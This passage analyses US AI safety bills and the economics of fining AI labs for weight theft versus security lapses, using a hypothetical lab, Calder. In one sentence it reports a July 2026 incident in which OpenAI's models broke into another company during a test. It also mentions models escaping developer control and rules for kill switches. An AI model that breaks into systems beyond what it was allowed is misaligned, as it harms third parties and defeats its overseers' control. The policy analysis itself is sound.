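### The SAFE AI Act and liability for what models do

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes legislation that would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules under it. The announcement gives no fine amounts and does not single out the protection of model weights.

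The draft that followed would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This is the clearest outcome-based element in the three main bills, but it fits theft poorly. The criminals who used Calder's model against a hospital meant it to do what it did, so its actions were probably not "unintended" in the relevant sense. The provision fits the July 2026 incident much better, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test.

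The same draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would mainly assess models, but because they would work alongside research teams every day, they would be more likely than a yearly auditor to notice an extra copy of the weights. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

### How refusing approval differs from a fine

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model, which amounts to a licensing system. The government can fine Calder only if it discovers and proves a lapse, and the law limits the amount. It could refuse approval under the Act without normally having to show that Calder had broken a rule, and Calder would earn nothing from the new model until it satisfied the regulator.

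The cost of a refusal therefore grows with the value of the model, and no one has to choose a figure. If Calder expected $200 million a month from a new model, a two-month delay would postpone $400 million in revenue, more than four times the $90 million in fines that the second copy might bring under the FRONTIER Act. But a refusal is hard to adjust. A court can set a small fine for overdue staff training, but blocking a major product for the same lapse would be excessive, and officials might overlook the lapse instead. Approval with conditions would give them a middle option.

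MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, under which developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This kind of review measures how dangerous a stolen model would be rather than how easily someone could steal it, although the NSA might recommend better protection for a model it found dangerous.

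A check at release also comes late for weight security, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends and a lab may use a model internally for months before selling it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to stop the theft of weights before they train more powerful models. He thinks China may well be stealing weights already, though nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft from a leading US lab.

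Wiblin's condition would slow a lab down, and at least one lab has voluntarily accepted a delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Fines for lacking an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act would set higher daily fines than the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their most powerful systems, under rules from the Department of Homeland Security. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to slow or shut down a system. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train and brought in at least $500 million the previous year for an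 operator offering them to others.

This would punish a lapse, but not weak security against theft. A company can have an excellent off switch and still protect its models poorly, and the switch will not work on a copy running on someone else's computers. The revenue test also leaves out models not yet on sale, including some that thieves might want most. Companies would have 15 days to report covered incidents, which is a long time if a model has been stolen.

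### Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for federal law that is separate from the company's own safety framework. The proposals would cover only companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to maintain a security program and undergo regular simulated attacks.

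Anthropic's list of conduct that should draw civil penalties is narrower than its list of duties. It includes missed evaluations, publications and reports, but not a failed security program. Under these proposals, if testers broke into Calder's network, found the second copy and told management, Calder might face no fine for leaving it there, though it could be fined for failing to file a report.

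Anthropic's later draft bill, the AEGIS Act, does not appear to fill this gap. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the bill's main duties, which include testing models for serious risks, publishing safety plans, protecting whistleblowers and reporting major safety incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. The summary does not mention a security program or simulated attacks. A safety plan could still cover weight security, as it does in California, whose laws supplied some of the draft's language. If the draft also uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, Calder would again have nothing to report in June.

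The draft would make it harder to suspend a model than the FRONTIER Act would. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and could do so only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Requiring a judge's order would protect labs from officials who act on weak evidence, but getting the order would take time.

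In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous releases harder to block than they are today. Amodei's November outline was closer to the congressional bills, calling for independent safety testing and government authority to block models that testers find unsafe.

### The votes a bill would need

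Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu still wants his kill switch bill to pass before the current Congress ends in early January, when any bill that has not passed will expire.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so a united Democratic party would have to win over four Republicans. President Trump is a bigger obstacle. He has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and prefers voluntary commitments, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst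 harms* (2026). If everyone voted, overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

Wiblin doubts that a strong general AI bill could reach those numbers without losing much of its force. He is more hopeful about narrow measures that both parties already like, and thinks some of them could win 70 to 90 Senate votes. His first example is a rule against letting model weights be stolen.

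## How each kind of penalty changes what a lab spends on security

Regulators could penalize a lab for the theft of its model weights or for the weak security that allows it. Either penalty can give the lab a reason to spend more on security, but the two must be very different sizes, and they fail in different ways. Economists have studied the same choice for fires, pollution and corporate crime for decades, and much of their reasoning applies to AI labs with some arithmetic.

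### Size multiplied by chance

The usual starting point is Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which treats lawbreaking as an ordinary decision in which people compare what they would gain with what they might pay. If an offense brings in Y and the offender has a chance p of paying a fine f, the expected gain is Y − pf. A $10 million fine that offenders pay one time in ten costs them $1 million on average, and so does a $2 million fine that they pay half the time.

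Those two fines deter equally well only if the offender is risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average fine. Someone who dislikes risk will fear the rare $10 million fine more, and someone who likes risk will fear it less. Becker reported that people with experience of the courts generally thought the chance of getting caught mattered more than the size of the punishment, and that studies of seven serious crimes in the US had usually found the same. Companies may also depart from the formula. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) point out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that the managers of a public company bear much of the cost of preventing wrongdoing but do not directly pay the company's penalties. A remote chance of an enormous penalty may therefore matter less to them than the average suggests.

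The formula also seems to let governments spend less on enforcement. Inspectors and courts cost money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker found that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders would be to catch almost nobody and fine those few enormously. In practice, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when fines are that large. For AI labs, a bigger obstacle may be the limit on what a company can pay.

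### An upgrade the lab would rather not buy

Suppose the hypothetical lab Calder AI can buy a security upgrade for $100 million a year that would cut the yearly chance of someone stealing its weights from 10 percent to 4 percent. A theft would cost Calder $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. Nobody knows the real figures for any lab, but the important feature of this example is that most of the loss falls on outsiders.

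| Average yearly cost | Without the upgrade | With the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| The upgrade | $0 | $100 million |
| Theft losses to Calder | $50 million | $20 million |
| Theft losses to everyone else | $500 million | $200 million |
| Calder's total | $50 million | $120 million |
| Total for everyone | $550 million | $320 million |

The upgrade would cost Calder $100 million and prevent $30 million of its own losses, so its managers would decline it. For society as a whole, including Calder, the upgrade would prevent $330 million in losses. A penalty can change the managers' decision if it adds at least $70 million a year to Calder's cost of going without the upgrade.

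How large the penalty must be depends on what triggers it. Under a lapse-based penalty, the law requires the upgrade and inspectors look for labs that lack it. If they catch half of those labs, a fine of $140 million costs an offender $70 million on average.

Now suppose the law instead makes Calder pay after any theft, however careful the lab was, and that half of all thefts come to light. The upgrade lowers Calder's yearly chance of paying from 5 percent to 2 percent, which saves it, on average, 3 percent of the penalty each year. That saving reaches $70 million only when the penalty is about $2.3 billion, nearly 17 times the fine for the lapse.

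A fault standard works with a smaller penalty. If Calder owes nothing after a theft as long as it has the upgrade, buying the upgrade lowers its chance of paying from 5 percent to zero, so a penalty of $1.4 billion is enough. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard law professor Steven Shavell showed that, for accidents in general, a careful party owes nothing under a fault standard, while under strict liability care only makes it less likely to owe anything.

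Even with the upgrade, Calder's weights cost other people an average of $200 million a year because of the remaining 4 percent risk. Calder pays none of that under a lapse-based penalty or a fault standard, so it would keep a model that earned it $150 million a year after all its other costs, even though society would be better off without the model. Arlen and Kraakman argue that only strict liability makes a company take such costs fully into account, with a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. For Calder, that penalty would be $5 billion divided by one half, or $10 billion.

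### What the legal maximums would do

The maximum penalties in current laws and bills differ so much that some would give Calder ample reason to buy the upgrade and others almost none. Suppose Calder has an annual turnover of $50 billion, so the EU's 3 percent limit is $1.5 billion. The table below shows how much each maximum would add to the yearly cost of going without the upgrade if half of lapses and half of thefts are discovered. Calder buys the upgrade if the figure is at least $70 million.

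| Maximum penalty | As a fine for the lapse | As a penalty for any theft | As a penalty for theft under a fault standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation | $0.5 million | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| $1 million per day, for a full year | $183 million | $11 million | $18 million |
| 3% of turnover ($1.5 billion) | $750 million | $45 million | $75 million |

No law in force fines a theft, so the last two columns are hypothetical.

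Because California caps fines at $1 million per violation, they would hardly affect Calder's decision, even if the state caught every lapse. Calder saves about $190,000 a day by going without the upgrade, so in less than a week it would save enough to cover the maximum fine for one violation. A prosecutor would need to prove around 140 separate violations to make the total fine large enough to change the decision.

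The federal FRONTIER Act's $1 million per day would work much better because the fine grows for as long as the lab keeps saving money. With a one-in-two chance of getting caught, each day without the upgrade costs Calder $500,000 in expected fines, above the $190,000 it saves. The expected fine would still exceed the savings if regulators caught only one lapse in five, but they would have to establish when the lapse began.

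A fine at the EU's limit of $1.5 billion would deter Calder even if regulators caught only one lapse in 20. As a penalty for any theft, the same amount would add only $45 million a year to the cost of going without the upgrade, too little to make Calder buy it. Under a fault standard, which penalizes a theft only if the lab was at fault, it would add $75 million, just enough to change Calder's decision. If regulators could prove fault in only nine cases out of ten, the figure would drop to $67.5 million and Calder would not buy the upgrade.

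Fines capped at a percentage of turnover also deter smaller companies less. A lab with $1 billion in turnover could face a fine of at most about $30 million under the 3 percent rule, much less than the $140 million needed to deter the lapse.

### How a penalty for theft can discourage monitoring

A lab has some control over whether a theft is discovered. Suppose Calder has bought the upgrade and faces a $1.5 billion penalty for any discovered theft. Better network monitoring would raise the chance of discovery from 20 percent to 50 percent. With a 4 percent yearly chance of theft, this would add $18 million a year to Calder's expected fines, on top of the price of the monitoring. Without the upgrade, it would add $45 million a year.

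Monitoring might also stop a theft partway or give the government time to respond. But other people would get much of that benefit, and Calder would pay all of the fines.

Strict liability can discourage a company from monitoring for wrongdoing and reporting it, because doing so produces evidence against the company. Arlen (1994) examined this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman built it into a wider comparison of liability rules. They separate measures that make wrongdoing harder, such as screening staff, which strict liability encourages, from measures that make it more likely to be discovered, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting. Their subject is crime by a company's own employees, which fits a bribed engineer better than a foreign hacking team, but the effect on monitoring is similar.

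Penalties for compromise can also make a lab's warnings to its staff less credible. Calder might warn its staff that it will investigate any suspicious copying of weights and report it to the police. An employee considering a bribe could realize that such a report might cost Calder $1.5 billion, and doubt that the company would make one. The warning becomes more believable if the law also punishes the company for failing to investigate or report.

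A fine for poor monitoring could remove the disincentive in Calder's case. If inspectors catch half of the labs that lack the required monitoring, a $36 million fine would cancel the $18 million disincentive, though Calder would still need a reason to pay for the monitoring itself. A fault standard would also remove the disincentive for a lab that is sure its safeguards are adequate, because the lab would owe nothing for the thefts it discovered, but a lab with poor safeguards would still have a reason not to look for thefts.

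Arlen and Kraakman prefer to combine the approaches, with a high penalty for wrongdoing and a large reduction for companies that monitor and report. If half of thefts are discovered, the smallest strict penalty that would make the upgrade worth buying for Calder is about $2.3 billion. If a lab refused to monitor and only a fifth were discovered, the penalty would have to be about $5.8 billion to keep the lab from gaining by its refusal. Even the reduced penalty is above the EU's limit for a company of Calder's size.

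Fines for lapses can have a similar effect on internal reviews. A review that lists every missing safeguard leaves a record that regulators might obtain. If that record raised the regulators' chance of learning about Calder's missing upgrade from 50 to 80 percent, a $140 million fine would cost Calder another $42 million on average. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had given companies some legal protection for their own environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman thought these privileges did not give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

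### When the required controls are out of date

A fine for a lapse is useful only if the rule it enforces requires measures worth their cost. Suppose the law requires Calder's upgrade by name, and attackers then find ways around most of it, so it reduces the yearly risk of theft only to 8 percent. The losses it prevents for society fall from $330 million to $110 million, barely more than its $100 million cost. If it reduced the risk only to 9 percent, it would prevent $55 million in losses, and requiring it would waste money.

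Calder's own benefit would also shrink, from $30 million to $10 million. Calder would then rather risk the $140 million fine, which would cost it $70 million on average, than comply. A regulator could raise the fine above $180 million and force Calder to buy the outdated upgrade. But the same $100 million might have bought newer protection that still reduced the risk to 4 percent, in which case every year the old rule stayed in place would cost society $220 million in preventable losses.

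A penalty for theft avoids this problem because Calder pays when a theft occurs, so it can choose whichever protection works best. A general duty to have adequate security, like the EU's, also avoids it. There is some separate evidence on how labs and attackers have responded to specific security rules.

### Four tests, and theft by a foreign state

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, offers a way to choose between these approaches. Safety regulation normally punishes the missing precaution, as a lapse-based penalty does. Liability makes the injurer pay after harm has occurred, as an outcome-based penalty does, though the money goes to the victims. Shavell compared them on four points:

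- whether the government or the company knows more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm;
- how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell concluded that liability suits most ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules. Theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence service seems much more like these hazards, though not in every respect.

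Differences in knowledge don't clearly favor either approach. Calder knows where its weights are, who works with them and which measures would slow its research down. The government may know which foreign agencies are targeting the company and how they operate. Shavell (2012) argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that greater expertise does not by itself justify inspections and fines, because experts can publish a standard and let courts apply it after an accident. That works for fire safety, but it would work less well when the most useful knowledge comes from secret intelligence.

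The chance that a theft goes undiscovered is a strong reason to penalize lapses rather than thefts. A state that steals weights to study or copy the model has good reason to keep the theft secret. Suppose only one such theft in 20 is ever discovered. To make the upgrade worth buying for Calder, the penalty would have to be about $23 billion if it applied to any theft, or $14 billion if it applied only when the lab was at fault. The fine for the lapse could stay at $140 million, since it does not depend on anyone discovering the theft.

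Even if the theft is discovered, making Calder pay for the harm requires proof that the harm came from the stolen copy and not from another model. Some of the harm, such as a rival state's military gains, may have no individual victim who could sue.

Penalizing labs only after a theft costs less to administer. Shavell's 2012 paper illustrates why with a restaurant that can install sprinklers for $2,000, which lowers the risk of a fire from 4 percent to 1 percent. A fire would do $100,000 of damage. Checking for sprinklers costs $500 per restaurant if an inspector visits them all. If a court checks only after a fire, the average cost is $5 per restaurant, because the threat of a lawsuit leads restaurants to install sprinklers, and only 1 percent of them then have a fire.

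Random inspections narrow the gap but do not close it. With a $100,000 fine, an inspector has to visit 2 percent of restaurants to make sprinklers worth installing, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant. A restaurant without sprinklers faces a 4 percent chance that a fire will bring it to court, which is enough to persuade it to install them. Once it has, the court needs to check only 1 percent of the time, while inspectors must keep visiting 2 percent of restaurants even when all of them comply.

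Inspecting only after a theft is discovered saves little at frontier labs. If a thorough inspection of Calder cost $5 million, inspecting every year would cost $4.9 million more than waiting for a theft to be discovered, while the upgrade saves society a net $230 million. There are also only a few such labs to inspect, compared with many thousands of restaurants. Shavell assumed that checking costs the same before and after an accident, and noted that an accident may destroy the evidence. A skilled intruder may also destroy evidence deliberately.

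Strict liability may also do little to improve protection against theft by the most capable states. If such a state would succeed about as often with or without the upgrade, Calder cannot save much in penalties by buying it. The penalty would then act mostly as a tax on possessing dangerous weights, which might be useful if the weights should not exist. A fine for the lapse would make Calder spend money on protection that barely works, so neither kind of penalty gives a good result until better defenses exist.

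### Penalties a lab cannot pay

Shavell's 1986 article explains why a company's ability to pay affects how much it spends on safety. Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they cannot pay the full amount a court orders. A person with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment like a possible $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could cause billions of dollars in nuclear accident losses may build a plant it should not build and then spend too little on safety.

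Suppose a smaller lab has the same choice as Calder but only $1 billion left to lose after a theft. If the lab is penalized for any theft, the upgrade is worth at most 3 percent of that $1 billion, or $30 million in avoided penalties, however large the official penalty. Under a fault standard it is worth $50 million. Both amounts are below the $70 million needed. The lab could still pay the $140 million fine for a lapse, so that fine would still get it to upgrade.

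Shavell shows that a fault standard keeps injurers careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, as it does in this example. Shavell's model treats care as effort that costs no money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care does cost money, strict liability can lead to more care than a fault standard does. Security is expensive, but a $100 million upgrade hardly changes what a company with tens of billions of dollars could pay in penalties, so the disagreement probably matters mainly for smaller labs.

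Even the largest labs could be judgment proof against the worst outcomes. If criminals used a stolen model to cause $500 billion in damage, a company with $50 billion would have no financial reason to worry about the other $450 billion. A legal cap has the same effect on a company that could easily pay more. Under a $1 million cap, the penalty gives Calder no more reason to prevent a $5 billion theft than if it owned only $1 million, though it would still want to avoid its own losses.

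Compulsory insurance, one of several remedies Shavell reviews, would make a lab pay for the average harm in advance. If Calder had to insure itself against a $5 billion bill after any discovered theft, a fair premium would be $250 million a year without the upgrade and $100 million with it, and the difference would be enough to persuade Calder to buy the upgrade. But an insurer that could not check Calder's security would charge the same premium either way, and Calder might then take even less care than a company with no insurance. Insurance would therefore require much the same inspections as a rule about lapses, with the insurer paying for them.

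Requiring minimum assets would exclude labs that could not pay, but also careful small labs that could pay for the average harm but not the worst. Making parent companies liable would help where a rich owner controls a poorer lab. The threat of prison could influence managers when financial penalties do not, though imprisonment burdens society. Direct safety rules require precautions whatever the company's wealth, but they do not make it pay for harm that still occurs when it complies.

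### Using a rule and a penalty together

If neither approach works in every case, a legislature can use both. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that this is generally better than relying on one. A regulator does not know exactly how dangerous each company is, and the threat of liability is too weak for companies that might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A minimum standard makes those companies take some precautions, and liability can push the more dangerous companies to do more than the minimum.

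Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, a company can pay and will face a lawsuit, but it does not know how much care a court will demand. According to Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), the working paper that preceded the article, more care reduces both the harm the company might have to pay for and the chance that a court will find it at fault. The company takes too little care if the standard is very unclear, but it may take too much if the standard is almost clear, because a little extra care then makes losing in court much less likely.

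An unclear standard can weaken a lab's incentive to improve its security, as Calder's example shows. Under a fault standard with a clear rule, the $1.5 billion penalty added $75 million a year to the cost of going without the upgrade. Suppose instead that the standard is unclear, and Calder expects to lose in court 70 percent of the time without the upgrade and 40 percent of the time with it. Its expected penalties are then $52.5 million a year without the upgrade and $12 million with it. The difference is only $40.5 million, so Calder declines the upgrade.

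Kolstad and colleagues found that a minimum rule can correct the problem when companies take too little care. A court will not accept less than the minimum, so the company raises its estimate of what a court will demand and takes more care. The minimum should usually be lower than the ideal level of protection, because fear of liability will lead the company to add some protection beyond it. If companies are already doing too much, a minimum rule makes things worse. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed one more mild assumption, which they supplied.

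Uncertainty about the standard a court would apply is a realistic worry for weight security. The working paper gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that this standard is hard to predict, and AI labs are in a similar position. RAND's experts disagree about what would stop a state attacker, so a judge deciding whether Calder should have resisted a foreign intelligence service would have little settled practice to rely on.

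According to Shavell's 2012 paper, if a law uses both approaches, complying with the minimum rule should not protect a lab from liability. Regulators cannot list every worthwhile precaution. A fire code may require sprinklers but omit oily rags in a closet, and a court can still consider the rags after a fire. Similarly, a security rule might require isolated storage for Calder's main copy of the weights but not cover the second copy on an ordinary cluster.

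The minimum security that a rule should require depends on who is likely to steal the weights. In the working paper's model, the minimum should equal the ideal level of protection only when there is no chance that a court will hold the company liable. Theft by a state comes close to that case because it will probably stay secret, so the minimum would have to be nearly as high as the ideal. Criminals are more likely to use stolen weights in ways that people notice, so a lower minimum may be enough against them if a company with inadequate safeguards faces a large penalty after a theft.

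## Enforcing security rules before anything is stolen

A fine for a lapse can be far smaller than a penalty for theft and still persuade a lab to protect its weights. But the law has to define the lapse clearly enough for a court to recognize it, and somebody has to discover it. Regulators of power companies, government contractors and hospitals have worked on both problems for years, and their experience suggests what a security law for AI labs could achieve.

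### Three ways to define a lapse

A legislature can name controls that every lab must have. It can require each lab to follow its own published plan, as California does in SB 53. Or it can require "adequate" security, as the EU does, and let a regulator or court decide what that means. The choice determines what an enforcer would have to prove about the second copy of Calder AI's weights on the ordinary cluster.

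| Definition of a lapse | What an enforcer must prove about the copy | How Calder might escape a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a listed control | The cluster lacked a control that the law names | The list does not cover research clusters |
| Breaking its own plan | Calder's plan prohibited such copies | The plan is vague, or Calder has changed it |
| Falling short of "adequate" security | A competent lab would not have kept weights there | Experts disagree about what was adequate |

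A regulator needs expertise to write a good list before any violation, or to judge adequacy afterward in every disputed case. A rule based on the lab's own plan requires the least expertise from the regulator because the lab has done the technical work, but it also gives the lab the most control over what counts as a violation.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles for regulating frontier AI. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and tell developers more clearly what to do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which behavior would work best. A law can set a different level of detail for each requirement.

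They advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. The approach should probably become more rule-based over time. They list seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules from the start. Among other things, they assume that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to invent better ones, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

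These assumptions hold less well for basic weight security than for AI safety in general. Companies have restricted access to valuable files for decades, and the experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. A rule that every full copy of the weights must be on a registered, restricted system would not have been hard to write in 2024, and it would have covered Calder's second copy. The assumptions hold much better for defense against a foreign intelligence service, since the same experts could not agree on what would work. This supports fixed rules on the basics now, with a general duty of adequate protection against stronger attackers.

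### How a regulator finds out

Certification is the cheapest way to look for lapses. An executive signs a statement that the company meets the rules, and the law punishes false statements. Having to sign gives the executive a reason to ask questions, but executives can't disclose lapses the company doesn't know about. Calder's managers had never heard of the second copy, so they would probably have signed in good faith.

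A regulator that can demand documents, as the EU's AI Office can, does not have to accept the lab's own conclusions, but it has to know what to ask for. If it asked for Calder's list of approved storage locations, it would get an accurate copy of a list that omitted the cluster. Network logs or staff messages complaining about the slow interface might show the transfer, but a regulator would have little reason to request either unless it already suspected something.

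Employees know things that no official document records. At Calder, however, the researchers who made the copy knew the most about it, and they would have been reporting themselves. Colleagues who noticed it might not have realized that it broke a rule, and if they had reported it, their legal protection would have depended on their state and their job.

An independent auditor can go through logs, interview staff and check systems directly, which makes an audit the most thorough of these methods. How much the auditor finds depends on how much the lab lets them see.

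### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Unlike RAND's levels, they do not rate the lab's security, so a lab with weak protection could still undergo a very rigorous audit.

At lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. The paper sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more access to nonpublic information, less reliance on company statements and a broader review of the organization. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

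An AAL-1 audit of the product that Calder sells could easily miss a copy of the weights on a research cluster. An AAL-2 audit would be more likely to find it, particularly if the auditors searched places Calder had not listed. But a yearly audit might come after the theft. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes or incidents. Software that continuously searched for files the size of the weights might have found Calder's copy on the first day.

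Under Illinois's audit rule, labs will choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could attract more business. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that prevent labs from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, similar to the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Several of the coauthors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from a requirement to hire auditors, though the paper also calls for stricter control of auditors.

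The safe harbors in this proposal would protect good-faith safety research and auditing if auditors follow established best practices. A separate safe harbor for the lab under audit would help with a problem from the previous section, that a company creates evidence against itself when it looks for its own lapses. If the law waived the fine for lapses that an audit found and the lab promptly fixed, Calder would have less to fear from a thorough auditor.

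A broad waiver would also be easy to abuse. In the earlier example, Calder came out about $70 million a year ahead by not buying a security upgrade. With a guaranteed waiver, it could put off the upgrade until the auditor arrived and keep up to a year's savings. The waiver should therefore exclude lapses that managers already knew about. It would still cover the second copy, which they did not know about and which is the kind of lapse an audit should find. A lab should also not gain immunity for a problem that its audit was too shallow to find.

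### Fines on the power grid

Companies that run the North American power grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. Both bodies can enforce the standards, and a company can be fined for breaking one even if nobody has attacked it. In 2025, FERC set the maximum fine at $1,584,648 per violation per day. The FRONTIER Act's proposed penalty of $1 million a day is similar in form.

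Actual fines have been much lower than this maximum allows. In 2019, NERC announced a $10 million settlement, then a record, with a company that had committed 127 violations. SecurityWeek reported that NERC rated 13 of them serious and the vast majority moderate or medium. The settlement averaged about $79,000 per violation. At the current maximum, a single violation lasting a week could cost more than the entire settlement. E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*, citing sources, identified the company as Duke Energy and reported that it had ignored the rules for years. Duke had more than 7 million electricity customers, so the fine came to less than $1.50 per customer.

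This suggests that an AI security law's maximum penalty may be a poor guide to the fines regulators will actually impose. The calculations in the previous section assumed that regulators would impose the full amount, and the $140 million fine that would have persuaded Calder to buy its upgrade is 14 times the grid's record settlement. But the settlement also required the company to fix its continuing violations. Such an order could force Calder to buy the upgrade from then on, whatever the size of the fine, though Calder would keep what it had already saved.

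NERC declined to name the company, citing security concerns, and published a heavily redacted notice. Attackers could use a list of a power company's weaknesses, or an AI lab's. But secrecy also spares the company embarrassment, which for a large firm might be worse than the fine. A regulator could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and publicity by naming the company only after it has fixed the problems.

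Grid regulators also have many cases to handle. Five of the CIP standards accounted for more than 800 reported failures to comply in 2025, while the most-reported operations and planning standard accounted for 89, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). NERC and its regional partners still cut their backlog of violations by nearly half that year. The high count alone doesn't show whether companies are careless, the rules are fussy or detection is good. FERC's nonpublic audits for fiscal 2025 found that most of the security processes they examined met the standards, but some potential violations and security risks remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

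### How rules fall behind

The objection that security rules go out of date applies even to the CIP standards, which were written to avoid this. FERC (2026) describes them as "results-based" and says that they do not specify a technology or method. But rules can assume a particular technology without naming it, and 11 of the standards needed updating before companies could make full use of virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several separate virtual computers and had been common in business for many years. FERC approved the changes in early 2026, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*.

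At the same time, FERC approved a second change, for equipment that the standards class as "low impact". Companies will have to protect remote users' passwords and detect intrusions on these systems, because an attacker could do serious damage by hitting many of them at once. A law for AI labs could leave a similar gap if it put strict controls on the servers that normally hold the weights and few on everything else. Calder's ordinary cluster would then fall into the lenient category even while it held a full copy. A rule that applied to any system holding the weights would avoid this.

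FERC's 2026 audits raised two more problems that apply to AI labs, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. The auditors found new generators that had started running before their owners registered them, and so before they came under oversight. Similarly, a lab could train a powerful model before regulators know it has crossed the legal threshold. The findings also covered the access that power companies give to AI tools, under a standard on who may access protected systems. Frontier labs use AI agents for much of their coding, and a rule about "staff" with access to weights might not cover the agents.

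A regulator can help keep security standards current by revising them more often than a legislature can amend a statute. Schuett and colleagues suggest writing different requirements at different levels of detail. This also helps, since rules for the controls most likely to age can stay general. For example, a rule against unregistered copies should last longer than one that names a particular encryption product.

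### Paying for a false promise

The US government can also penalize poor security as a broken promise to a customer. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe damages and penalties. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

In July 2025, Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a False Claims Act case. As described in the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that between February 2016 and September 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines with software vulnerabilities, had no adequate program for finding and fixing them, and falsely claimed that the software met recognized cybersecurity standards.

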